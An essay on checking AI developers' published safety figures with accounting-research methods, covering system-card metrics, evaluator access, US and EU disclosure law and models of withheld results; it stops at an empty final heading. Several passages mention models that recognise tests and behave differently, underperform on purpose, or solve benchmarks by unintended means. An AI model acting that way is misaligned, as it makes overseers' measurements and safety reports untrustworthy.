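# Checking AI developers' safety claims with the methods of accounting research

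## What AI developers report about safety and how accounting researchers test reports

Companies that build large AI models publish figures and judgements about how safe those models are. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' tests of their own products, and outsiders seldom see the underlying records. Shareholders and lenders have long relied on company managers' reports in the same way. Since the 1960s, accounting researchers have modelled managers' incentives, searched old filings and run controlled trials to learn when to believe a reported figure. Few people have yet applied these methods to AI safety claims, so most of the evidence that they work comes from accounting.

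Developers report on safety in three main documents. A system card, which some developers call a model card, accompanies a new model and describes its tests, results and safeguards. A risk report is a written argument that the risk from a developer's models is at a stated level. For example, the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment (the danger that a model acts against its makers' intentions) makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and gives an overall rating near the end. A safety framework is the developer's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced the company's first model at the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires safeguards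 even for use inside the company.

### How a safety metric comes about

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports a harmless response rate, the share of harmful prompts to which the model's answer did not facilitate the requested harm. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67 percent in one setting and 99.53 percent in another. Anthropic has since released a successor, which it presented in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but the older figure is a good example of how such a number is produced.

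The developer first picks a version of the model. Anthropic used the final snapshot from training and ran it in two settings. The 94.67 percent figure comes from the API, the interface through which programmers call the model, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places ahead of the user's words). The 99.53 percent figure comes from the consumer site claude.ai, with a near-final version of that site's system prompt. In both settings Anthropic left off safeguards that it applies in production, such as real-time probes. The choice of setting changes the failure rate by a factor of eleven, from 5.33 percent on the API to 0.47 percent on claude.ai.

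Anthropic's test prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, and each is a single request with no conversation before it. A model that refused everything would score 100 on harmlessness, so a separate set of benign prompts measures how often the model refuses requests it should answer. Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign prompts on the API and 0.34 percent on claude.ai.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the number of runs matters too. In its pages on harmful requests Anthropic prints a margin beside each rate, but neither the number of prompts and runs nor a definition of the margin. A reader can try to work backwards. If the margin *m* were a 95 percent interval for a simple random sample of *n* answers with harmless rate *p*, then

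*m* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

This gives about 3,600 graded answers for Fable 5.1 on the API, which had a margin of 0.73 points, and about 53,000 for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model that scored 96.34 percent with a margin of 0.16 points. Either Anthropic ran the two models very different numbers of times or the margin means something else, and the published pages do not show which.

Anthropic describes its grading of this test as "deliberately conservative". In one case the model declined to give a drug dose for injection but then explained how to make an injection safer. Many answers of this kind discouraged drug use, but the evaluation still flagged them for their procedural detail.

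The developer now has a verdict for every prompt, in every language and policy area, and has to choose what to publish. Anthropic gives the overall rate and separate rates for some areas, such as child safety. It says illegal substances account for most of the shortfall against Opus 5 but gives no rate for that area. The last step is to choose the wording. The executive summary replaces the 94.67 percent with a statement that the model gave undesirable responses "somewhat more often than recent Claude models". Three weeks later, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model's rate as "slightly lower" than Opus 5's, again without a number. A developer can also use the wording to warn readers. When OpenAI announced that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), against 59 percent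 for its predecessor, it specified "our set" of evaluations, which tells readers that OpenAI chose the questions itself.

### Errors of reporting and errors of measurement

A published figure can mislead in four ways. Misstatement and selective disclosure are reporting errors, because the developer's records hold better information than the public receives. The other two are measurement errors, which occur when a test does not measure the property it is named for or when the tested version differs from the released one. Measurement errors would mislead the public even if the developer reported its records accurately.

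A misstatement is a published figure or claim that differs from what the developer's own records support. Small ones come to light when developers correct them. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on several charts and corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one test. The records were presumably right. In two other cases, the published figure probably matched the records, but the records were wrong. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the web-search test BrowseComp from 83.97 to 83.73 percent after an improved detector found three more problems that the model had solved by unintended means. An auditor who only compared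 the document with the records would have caught the mislabelled charts but not the errors in these scores.

Selective disclosure means publishing favourable results and withholding others, without stating anything false. The position paper *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) grants that developers have incentives to do this. Outsiders have trouble telling a withheld result from one that never existed, as a dispute over Claude Mythos 5.2 shows. Anthropic reported that 43 percent of the transcripts in an automated audit scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A score of 6 means that the recognition was connected to a concrete choice by the model. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected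 that the company offers little or no estimate of how far this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If Anthropic has such an estimate and left it out, that is selective disclosure, but if nobody made one, the problem is a missing measurement. Readers cannot tell which it is from the system card alone.

Evaluation awareness is also a reason a test may not measure what it is supposed to, since a model that behaves well because it notices the test will get a score that overstates how well it behaves otherwise. A score may also be too low. Anthropic's conservative grading counts some advice on reducing harm as harmful, which may understate the harmless response rate. Other tests may be narrower than their names suggest. OpenAI planted two pieces of infrastructure as bait among unusually hard hacking exercises, and Astra never attacked them, but the company warns that this result does not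 establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

The tested version can differ from the released one in ordinary ways. The claude.ai figure for Fable 5.1 was measured with a near-final system prompt and without production safeguards, so the released product may well be safer than the figure suggests. Anthropic states both facts. Such a mismatch also becomes a reporting error when the wording hides it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits academic papers for this fault, examining, for instance, whether a published result for GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, informs readers about what AI can currently do. The audit covers claims about capability, but safety claims can go out of date in the same way.

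### The three methods and the choice among them

Accounting researchers use three kinds of method to investigate doubtful figures. In the analytical method, a researcher builds a mathematical model of how the people who write, read and audit reports behave given their incentives. The researcher specifies what a manager knows, gains by reporting a high figure and loses by lying, then solves for an equilibrium, in which nobody would gain by changing their own behaviour. In the archival method, the researcher studies existing records, such as company filings, system cards or crash reports. In the experimental method, the researcher assigns participants to different conditions and compares the outcomes. For example, half of the participants might read a report with an auditor's statement attached, while the other half read the same report without it.

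Archival research on AI has begun. *Silent Revision* (2026) studies undisclosed changes in developers' safety frameworks. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matches 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and finds that the filings covered half of the matched incidents.

In *Gathering Data for Archival, Field, Survey, and Experimental Accounting Research*, Bloomfield, Nelson and Soltes (2016) name five goals for a body of empirical research: to specify causal theories, to test whether variables move together as a theory predicts, to attribute that association to the theory and not to something else, to verify that the result is robust and general, and to put the result in context in a way that prompts new theory. Any one study will serve some of these goals at the expense of others.

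They then distinguish methods by which of five data-gathering tasks the researcher does and which the researcher leaves to other people or to nature. The right-hand columns below adapt the tasks to safety metrics, which the 2016 paper does not do.

| Task | If the researcher leaves it | If the researcher takes it on |
|---|---|---|
| Record observations for the study | Use the scores in a system card | Put the prompts to the model again |
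| Turn records into structured data | Download an existing incident database | Code the change logs of system cards by hand |
| Elicit the outcome | Observe what customers did after a release | Ask customers how far they trust the figure |
| Manipulate the supposed cause | Compare cards that give the number of runs with cards that do not | Give readers one or the other version at random |
| Control the setting | Accept whatever else happened that month | Hold model, price and news constant |

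Different combinations of these tasks define seven methods: prestructured archives, hand-collected archives, field studies, field experiments, surveys, laboratory studies and laboratory experiments. The two kinds of archival study differ in whether the researcher collects the data by hand. A laboratory study becomes a laboratory experiment when the researcher manipulates the supposed cause. In this scheme, a field study requires the researcher to record original data.

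The framework responds to a complaint William Vatter made in 1966, at the first conference of the *Journal of Accounting Research*, that researchers tend to work on problems for which data are available and overlook others that matter. Bloomfield and colleagues classified the articles in four leading journals and found a pattern consistent with his view. A large majority of articles on financial reporting, executive pay and taxation, where data are plentiful, used archives. In auditing and managerial accounting, where data are scarcer, more researchers ran experiments or did field studies. Researchers who study AI safety claims face the same temptation. They can freely download system cards but not the underlying results, so it is easier to compare documents with one another than to examine the tests behind them. How much they can examine beyond the documents depends on access rules and,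 in a few cases, on developers letting outside reviewers see internal records.

### Why researchers combine methods

Records show what people did when their own money or reputation was at stake, but they seldom show why. Evans, Feng and colleagues (2015) explain in *Points to Consider When Self-Assessing Your Empirical Accounting Research* that when A and B occur together, A may cause B, B may cause A, or some C may cause both. If developers who commission more outside testing have fewer incidents, the testing may have prevented incidents, or careful companies may both test more and cause less harm. An experimenter can address this problem by changing A before measuring B and holding the rest constant. But Evans and colleagues note that factors left out of the laboratory could offset or amplify the effect in the field. For example, a student who reads a system card for a participation fee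 has less at stake than a bank deciding whether to buy the model, and may respond to it differently.

Researchers can use theoretical models to work out what to look for, and sometimes to discover that they have been looking at the wrong thing. Breuer, Labro and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Bridging Theory and Empirical Research in Accounting*. A researcher sees only reported earnings and must separate the part that managers manipulated from the real performance of the business. Charts of many companies' earnings show a dip at zero, which researchers for years read as a trace of manipulation. In 2019 Hemmer and Labro built a model in which nobody manipulates anything, and the dip still appeared. They also found a stronger dip in cash flows, which contain no accruals (income or costs that a company books before or after the money moves) for a manager to adjust. Managers may still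 manage earnings, as Breuer and colleagues note, but the dip is a poor measure of it because researchers were wrong about what honest figures look like. Similarly, nobody could call a cluster of safety scores just past a threshold suspicious without first working out where honest scores would fall.

A single study can also combine these methods. Dikolli, Evans and colleagues (2013) argue that analytical models naturally complement archival and experimental data. The closest combination is structural estimation, in which a researcher assumes that a particular model produced the data and then estimates the model's unobserved quantities. Breuer and colleagues list the size of undetected misstatements among the quantities accounting researchers can estimate this way. The estimates are only as good as the assumed model, and nobody has decades of comparable reports from AI developers to fit a model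 to.

### Where the comparison with company accounts is weak

Company accounts follow common standards, but safety metrics have no agreed measurement rules, even within one developer. In August 2025 Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.76 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 94.67 percent for Fable 5.1 a year later. The earlier test was in English only, so we cannot conclude from these figures that the models got worse. Reported figures for the same model can also change. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 gives Fable 5 a refusal rate of 0.12 percent on benign child-safety prompts on claude.ai, while the later Fable 5.1 card gives it 0.45 percent. The margins of error overlap, and Anthropic attributes such shifts to routine updates of its evaluations. OpenAI says that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones. Thresholds are no better defined.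 In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) accepted Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk, but asked what higher number would have triggered it.

Researchers also have few AI developers to study. Archival accounting studies often draw on thousands of companies that file in the same form every year, while only a handful of developers publish detailed system cards for the most capable models. Developers may also be disclosing less. *Frontier Lag* cites a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers reveal. Researchers can get a larger sample by counting something other than developers, as *Whose Risks Count?* does with incidents.

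Double-entry bookkeeping also helps auditors check company accounts. Each transaction enters at least two accounts and the totals must agree, so a company that invents a sale must also record an invented customer debt, which somebody must explain later. Most safety metrics have no related figure to check them against, though developers occasionally publish enough for a partial check. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 68.2 on HealthBench Professional, with answers averaging 3,185 characters, before a deduction of 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. The deduction comes to 3.5 points, which leaves 64.7, the adjusted score OpenAI reports. The figures agree, but both inputs come from OpenAI, and a score from a misconfigured run could pass the same check.

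Many errors in company accounts come to light over time, because income that a company books must eventually arrive as cash. Refusal rates have no equivalent later check. Incidents are a partial substitute, and they sometimes lead a developer to change its claims. In its September card, Anthropic changed its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. But incidents come to light irregularly, and they are better evidence about broad judgements than about particular figures. A harmless response rate of 94.67 percent allows for about one failure in every nineteen harmful requests of the kind tested, so one harmful answer in public use would neither refute nor confirm the figure.

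## Who can see the records behind a published safety figure

An outsider who wants to check a harmless response rate can test the model or try to see the records of the developer's own test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide what an outside evaluator may receive into access to the model, information about it, and time. They wrote about tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons, but the categories also fit other safety metrics.

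### From public documents to full transcripts

A reader who has only the system card can compare its figures with one another and with those in earlier cards. A conflict between two figures exposes a misstatement. If a test from last year's card is missing from this year's, the reader can suspect selective disclosure but can't confirm it.

A paying customer can also send prompts to the released model. If a tester finds that the model responds safely to 90 percent of harmful prompts and the developer reported 95, the developer may have misreported, but the tester may also have used harder prompts, graded more strictly or tested a version with a different system prompt. Charnock and colleagues add that safeguards on the commercial product can hide the underlying model's capabilities, and that rate limits may keep testers from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result.

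Some evaluators get special access to a model before release. With black-box access, they can send prompts and read outputs but cannot see inside the model. The developer may also provide a version without harmlessness training, snapshots from different points in training, the model's raw reasoning, or a way to turn off the safety filters. This mostly helps with measurement errors. The raw reasoning can show whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because it refused, and an evaluator with two snapshots can compare the tested version with the released one by running the same prompts on both.

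Grey-box access also lets evaluators see part of the model's internals and train the model further on their own data. They may see log-probabilities, which give the model's odds for each next piece of text. For a question with a one-word answer, an evaluator who asks 100 times can estimate the chance of a given answer with a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, while one with the log-probabilities can read that chance off a single run. White-box access lets evaluators see all the model's internal activity and can help expose a model that underperforms on purpose. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

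Evaluators also need time to design and repeat tests. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. But during a longer window the developer may keep changing the model, and the evaluators may end up describing a version that is never released.

An evaluator with white-box access to a model might measure its refusal rate more precisely than the developer did and still not learn that the developer ran the test five times and published the best run. Charnock and colleagues grade the information a developer can share about its own results as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. At the minimal grade, the developer only makes assertions. OpenAI, for instance, attested to the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Financial auditors collect similar written statements from managers, but their standards do not let them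 treat these as a substitute for checking. At the substantial grade, the developer describes its methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals. The developer hands over full internal reports and test transcripts only at the comprehensive grade, which lets a reviewer recount and regrade the answers.

Even with access to transcripts, a reviewer can detect selective disclosure only if the set is complete. Financial auditors look for missing entries by taking records from outside the ledger, such as delivery notes, and checking that each one was entered. A reviewer of safety tests could similarly start from the logs of the computers that ran the tests and check that each run has a transcript. This is a proposed adaptation, and it would require access to still more records.

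| Access | Misstatement | Selective disclosure | Test misses the property it names | Tested and released versions differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | If figures conflict | Suspicion only | Sometimes, from the description of the test | If the developer states it |
| Ordinary paid use | Suspicion only | No | Partly, by trying other tests | Suspicion only |
| Special test access | Partly, by repeating the same test | No | Yes | Yes, with both versions |
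| Developer's assertions about internal results | No | No | No | No |
| Full results and transcripts | Yes | Yes, if complete | Partly, from the graded answers | Yes, if the records name the version |

Charnock and colleagues combine the categories into three Access Levels. AL1 is black-box access with mostly minimal information, AL2 adds grey-box access and a detailed account of the developer's methods, and AL3 adds white-box access and the full reports and transcripts. They think developers can clearly provide AL2 today, and they call AL3 experimental. An accountant would want the transcripts before white-box access, because a reviewer needs them to check a published figure against the records but has little use for the model's internal activity. A developer could provide the transcripts without giving white-box access.

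### What three US states make developers publish

California passed the first of three similar state laws, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), regards the three as a de facto national standard because developers of the most advanced models operate nationwide.

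The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card. Illinois calls for the summaries to be in machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims", which would spare archival researchers some hand-coding. But no state requires developers to publish the underlying results, and developers decide how much each summary contains.

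Some information goes only to officials. Developers must send them summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of the developers' models, normally every three months, and must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. All three states exempt these reports from their public-records laws. Officials will publish yearly anonymized totals of the incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, but researchers will not be able to match those totals to one developer's claims.

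Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted original for five years. An investigator with legal powers could compare the two versions later. But leaving an unfavourable result out of a summary is not a redaction, so readers see no sign of the omission.

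All three laws forbid a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A developer that knowingly inflated the result of a bioweapons test would break the rule. Selective disclosure would break it only if what was published misled readers, and a mistake like OpenAI's misconfigured health test would probably count as good faith. Many ordinary safety metrics, such as the refusal rate for questions about illegal drugs, also seem to fall outside the ban, because the laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

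| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

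Only the state's attorney general can sue for these fines. Members of the public who relied on a false safety claim cannot sue under the acts.

### The Illinois audit

An earlier draft of California's *SB 53* (CalMatters, 2025) would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement. Illinois adopted an audit requirement with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, the Daily Herald reported.

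The Illinois auditor must have staff or contractors with technical expertise in AI safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require auditors to read the material on its premises and may forbid notes and copies. The auditor then writes a signed report on whether the developer substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and officials also receive the redacted copy.

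The audit covers compliance with the section of the act that contains the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor could reasonably compare claims about catastrophic risk with the test records. The act does not require an opinion on any particular figure. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet written generally accepted standards for measuring refusals or dangerous capabilities.

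Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, which tracks changes in AI companies' safety policies, doubts that audits of this kind will achieve much. She points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies write the frameworks an auditor would judge them against. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. By her account, it is much thinner than the company's voluntary policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because the company designed it to be easy to pass. She prefers the arrangement in financial reporting, where a private board of experts writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Dean Ball, a policy writer she cites, considers it a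 strength that SB 53 does not prescribe specific standards, because he thinks the technology is changing too fast for officials to define the best ones.

Gallagher's objection is strongest against checks of whether a company keeps its promises. It is weaker against checks for misstatements, because whether a published score matches the records does not depend on who wrote the framework. The auditor would still need an outside standard of materiality to decide how large a mismatch must be to matter.

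### The European Union

The EU AI Act relies more on officials and less on publication. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The public gets a summary of the training data, and the authorities get the technical documentation on request. A voluntary code of practice adds detail. Developers who sign it write a safety framework and a report on each model, send both to the AI Office, and publish shortened versions where that helps assess or reduce the risk. They may cut material that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

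The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a request. Because that rule covers only answers to the Commission, it does not apply to a misleading system card. The maximum fines are much larger than those in the American laws. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was nearing $20 billion a year in early 2026. Three percent of that is about $600 million, six hundred times California's maximum for one violation. Whether fines of either size would deter a developer also depends on the chance of being caught.

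The act requires no yearly audit like the one in Illinois, but signatories of the code must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues read the code as requiring at least 20 business days for most evaluations and, where appropriate, access to past test results and training data. They match AL1 to the code's term "best practice", AL2 to "state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods, but concede that the text leaves room for disagreement. On their reading, a developer could meet the minimum by making assertions about its internal tests without showing evaluators the transcripts.

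### How far securities law reaches

US securities law protects investors, so it covers a safety claim only when the claim is material to them. Courts consider a fact material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would find it important. For uncertain events, they weigh both the probability of the event and the size of its effect. Overstating a refusal rate by one percentage point would be unlikely to pass this test, but concealing an incident that could drive away the company's largest customers might.

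Private companies must obey the rules against fraud but need not make regular disclosures. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) explains how companies as large as OpenAI and Anthropic, both private when it was published in October 2025, had avoided making them. Until 2012, a company had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission once it had 500 shareholders of record. Congress then raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who fall short of a wealth or income test, and stopped counting employees paid in shares. An investment vehicle that pools many people's money counts as one shareholder. Once a company's shares trade on an exchange, it must publish annual and quarterly reports and announce certain events within four business days on Form 8-K.

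Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings made by 1,741 companies from November 2022 to September 2025 and found that almost all concerned commercial ventures, such as licensing and cloud agreements. They propose adding a dedicated entry for AI incidents, modelled on a 2023 rule for cyberattacks, and a standing section on AI risk in annual reports. They would also undo the 2012 changes so that large private developers had to file. This would give archival researchers dated, comparable records, but investors and the public do not always care about the same harms, since a model could become more dangerous without becoming less profitable.

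### Reasons for secrecy and ways to meet them

Developers have several reasons to keep test records private. A transcript of a biology test may contain details about a pathogen, and a list of successful jailbreaks would help attackers. Rivals could learn from training data or safety methods. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can use log-probabilities to work out features of a model's design, and that evaluators who serve several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Providing access also takes staff time. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, add that releasing usage logs to researchers may expose a company to lawsuits. These are strong reasons to withhold transcripts, but much weaker reasons to withhold the number of prompts, the number of runs or the definition of an error margin, which would be of little use to a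 terrorist or a competitor.

Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting confidential material with methods other industries already use. A developer can black out hazardous passages, let reviewers read documents in a guarded room, issue accounts that expire automatically, and log every file a reviewer opens. It can also ask reviewers to sign non-disclosure agreements, though depending on their terms, these may keep a reviewer from publishing an unwelcome result.

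Developers may suspend people who test models through ordinary accounts, because a study of refusals requires sending thousands of harmful requests. A safe harbour would protect testers who act in good faith from suspension or lawsuits. Strauss, Moure and colleagues think that some kind of liability safe harbour is probably necessary before companies will build research access to their logs. They expect that without one, researchers will have to rely on partnerships between companies and public bodies.

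Cryptography could in principle let a developer prove a test result without showing anyone the model. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string *c* = H(*w*, *r*) computed from the model's weights *w* (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and a random number *r*. Nobody can recover the weights from *c*, and the developer cannot later swap in other weights that give the same string. After running a fixed test *T*, the developer publishes a score *s* and a zero-knowledge proof of this statement:

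there exist *w* and *r* such that H(*w*, *r*) = *c* and *T*(*w*) = *s*.

Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the weights beyond the statement it proves. It would rule out a misstated score. If the developer also proved that its public product ran on the weights behind *c*, that would rule out a switch of models, but it would rule out a change of system prompt only if the commitment also covered the prompt. The method would not show that the test was any good. It also would not stop selective disclosure, because a developer could run twenty tests and prove only the best result, unless it had committed in advance to publishing all of them. For now the method is only a proposal for the largest models. Charnock and colleagues judge that such tools must become more efficient on large computations before developers can rely on them at scale. An evaluator could instead run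 its test on a developer's model inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment, but all parties would still have to be online at once.

### How researchers reach confidential records in other fields

Accounting researchers have obtained some of their best confidential data from regulators instead of companies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It publishes part of each inspection report, but by law it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. The board has hired academics as research fellows, who have published studies based on its unpublished inspection data. The Internal Revenue Service has given outside researchers similar access to tax returns through its Joint Statistical Research Program, in which they work with its staff on approved projects.

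Because the regulator already has the records, no single company can turn a researcher away. But the regulator chooses the projects, and other researchers cannot easily repeat the analysis. Inspectors also tend to pick the audits they consider risky, so their findings do not describe the average audit. A state agency could offer fellowships of this kind for AI, but its files would hold incident reports and summaries of risk assessments and, in Illinois, redacted audit reports. None of the three state laws makes developers routinely hand over the underlying results, so a fellow could compare these documents with each other but could seldom check a figure against its source.

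A rule in the EU's Digital Services Act avoids this limit because the data stay with the company until a researcher needs them. Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants to study the risks these services pose to society applies to a national regulator. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the funding and show how the data will be kept secure. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the company to provide access. The company has 15 days to ask for changes because it lacks the data or because access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, and it must suggest another way to meet the request. The researcher must publish the results free of charge.

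The AI Act gives researchers no right to request the records behind a published safety figure. If legislators added one, a researcher could ask for the records of every run of a particular test on a particular model. A developer that feared for its trade secrets would have to propose another form of access, such as a reading room, instead of refusing.

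## Models of withheld results and what silence reveals

A reader who cannot demand the records behind a safety figure can still ask why a developer published no figure. Economists and accounting researchers have modeled this question since about 1980. In the simplest models, readers infer from silence that the result was bad. Later models include reasons why a company could withhold a bad result without readers assuming the worst.

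### Why bad results should come out anyway

Suppose a seller offers closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may print the number, print nothing, or print something vague but true, such as "at least three". Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argues that a rational buyer who sees no label should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said so and charged more. The buyer should likewise assume that a box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven". The seller can foresee this and does best to print the true number. Grossman shows that the argument holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again and so has the most to gain by misleading.

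The same reasoning applies to safety scores. Suppose each developer's score is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and each wants readers to think as well of its model as possible. If nobody publishes, readers expect the average score, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 gains by publishing. The developers still silent then average 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 publish too. The average of the rest falls to 0.125, and so on, until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling.

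Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives a short proof that unravelling cannot stop early. Suppose developers below some threshold *T* stayed silent. A developer exactly at the threshold would have to do equally well by publishing, which earns a valuation of *T*, and by staying silent, which earns the average score below *T*:

*T* = E[*x* | *x* ≤ *T*].

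But the average of scores between 0 and *T* is always less than *T*, so the developer at the threshold would publish.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several facts about a product but cannot misreport any. In equilibrium the buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any missing fact is unfavourable, so the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase.

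Both proofs rest on strong assumptions:

- Readers know that the reporter has a result.
- Publishing the result costs nothing.
- Readers can verify what the reporter publishes, so lying does not pay.
- Readers are sceptical enough to assume the worst of silence.
- Everyone agrees on which results are better.

Grossman requires claims to be verifiable. A buyer can count the oranges in a box, but cannot check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because "best" has no precise meaning. A developer's claim that a new model is its safest yet is just as imprecise unless the developer says which tests it means.

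Readers' scepticism matters just as much. If half of readers reason as Grossman's buyer does and the other half take silence to mean an average score, the valuation of a silent developer is halfway between *T*/2 and 0.5. Setting this equal to *T* gives *T* = 1/3, so the bottom third of developers stay silent even though everyone knows they have results. Researchers have run laboratory experiments to test how sceptical real readers are.

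### Silence when publishing is costly

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia published a model in which a reporter pays a cost *c* to disclose. In Smith's version of it, a developer publishes only if its score beats the valuation of silence by at least *c*, so the threshold satisfies

*T* − *c* = E[*x* | *x* ≤ *T*].

If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average below *T* is *T*/2, so the equation gives *T* = 2*c*. If the cost of publishing is 0.1, developers scoring below 0.2 stay silent, and readers value them at 0.1, which is their true average. A developer scoring exactly 0.2 ends up with 0.1 whether it publishes or stays silent. If the cost is 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

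Part of this cost is commercial. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, calls information proprietary if releasing it could change the firm's future earnings before senior managers' pay is deducted. Smith explains that the effect depends on what the news means for rivals. A developer that shows its own model resists jailbreaks unusually well may win customers and discourage competitors, so it has reason to publish. If the result instead shows that a cheap training method would protect anyone's model, competitors can copy the method, so the developer may prefer to keep it secret, even though the public would benefit if every developer used it.

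Publishing test prompts can also help attackers. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that it may spoil the test as well, because outsiders find it harder to establish that a developer did not train its model on the published prompts. It recommends publishing aggregate results and sharing the details only with affected organisations and authorised reviewers. On this view, most of the harm comes from publishing the details. If publishing the aggregate score alone does a developer only 0.01 of harm on the scale above, only the lowest-scoring 2 percent of developers have reason to withhold it, and a developer that cites hazards as its reason for publishing no score deserves suspicion.

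More outside testing may not make up for a developer's silence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosure is costly, better outside information can leave readers worse off. A developer with a good score expects that information to move readers towards the truth anyway, so it has less reason to publish. They do not find this problem when concealment is costly instead.

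Readers may also disagree about what counts as a good result. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news makes another party more likely to take an action that harms the firm. In some equilibria, the firm publishes only moderate results. A very high score on a hacking test might also attract customers but alarm regulators. If a developer withheld very high scores as well as very low ones, readers could no longer infer from silence that a score was very low.

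### Silence when there may be no result

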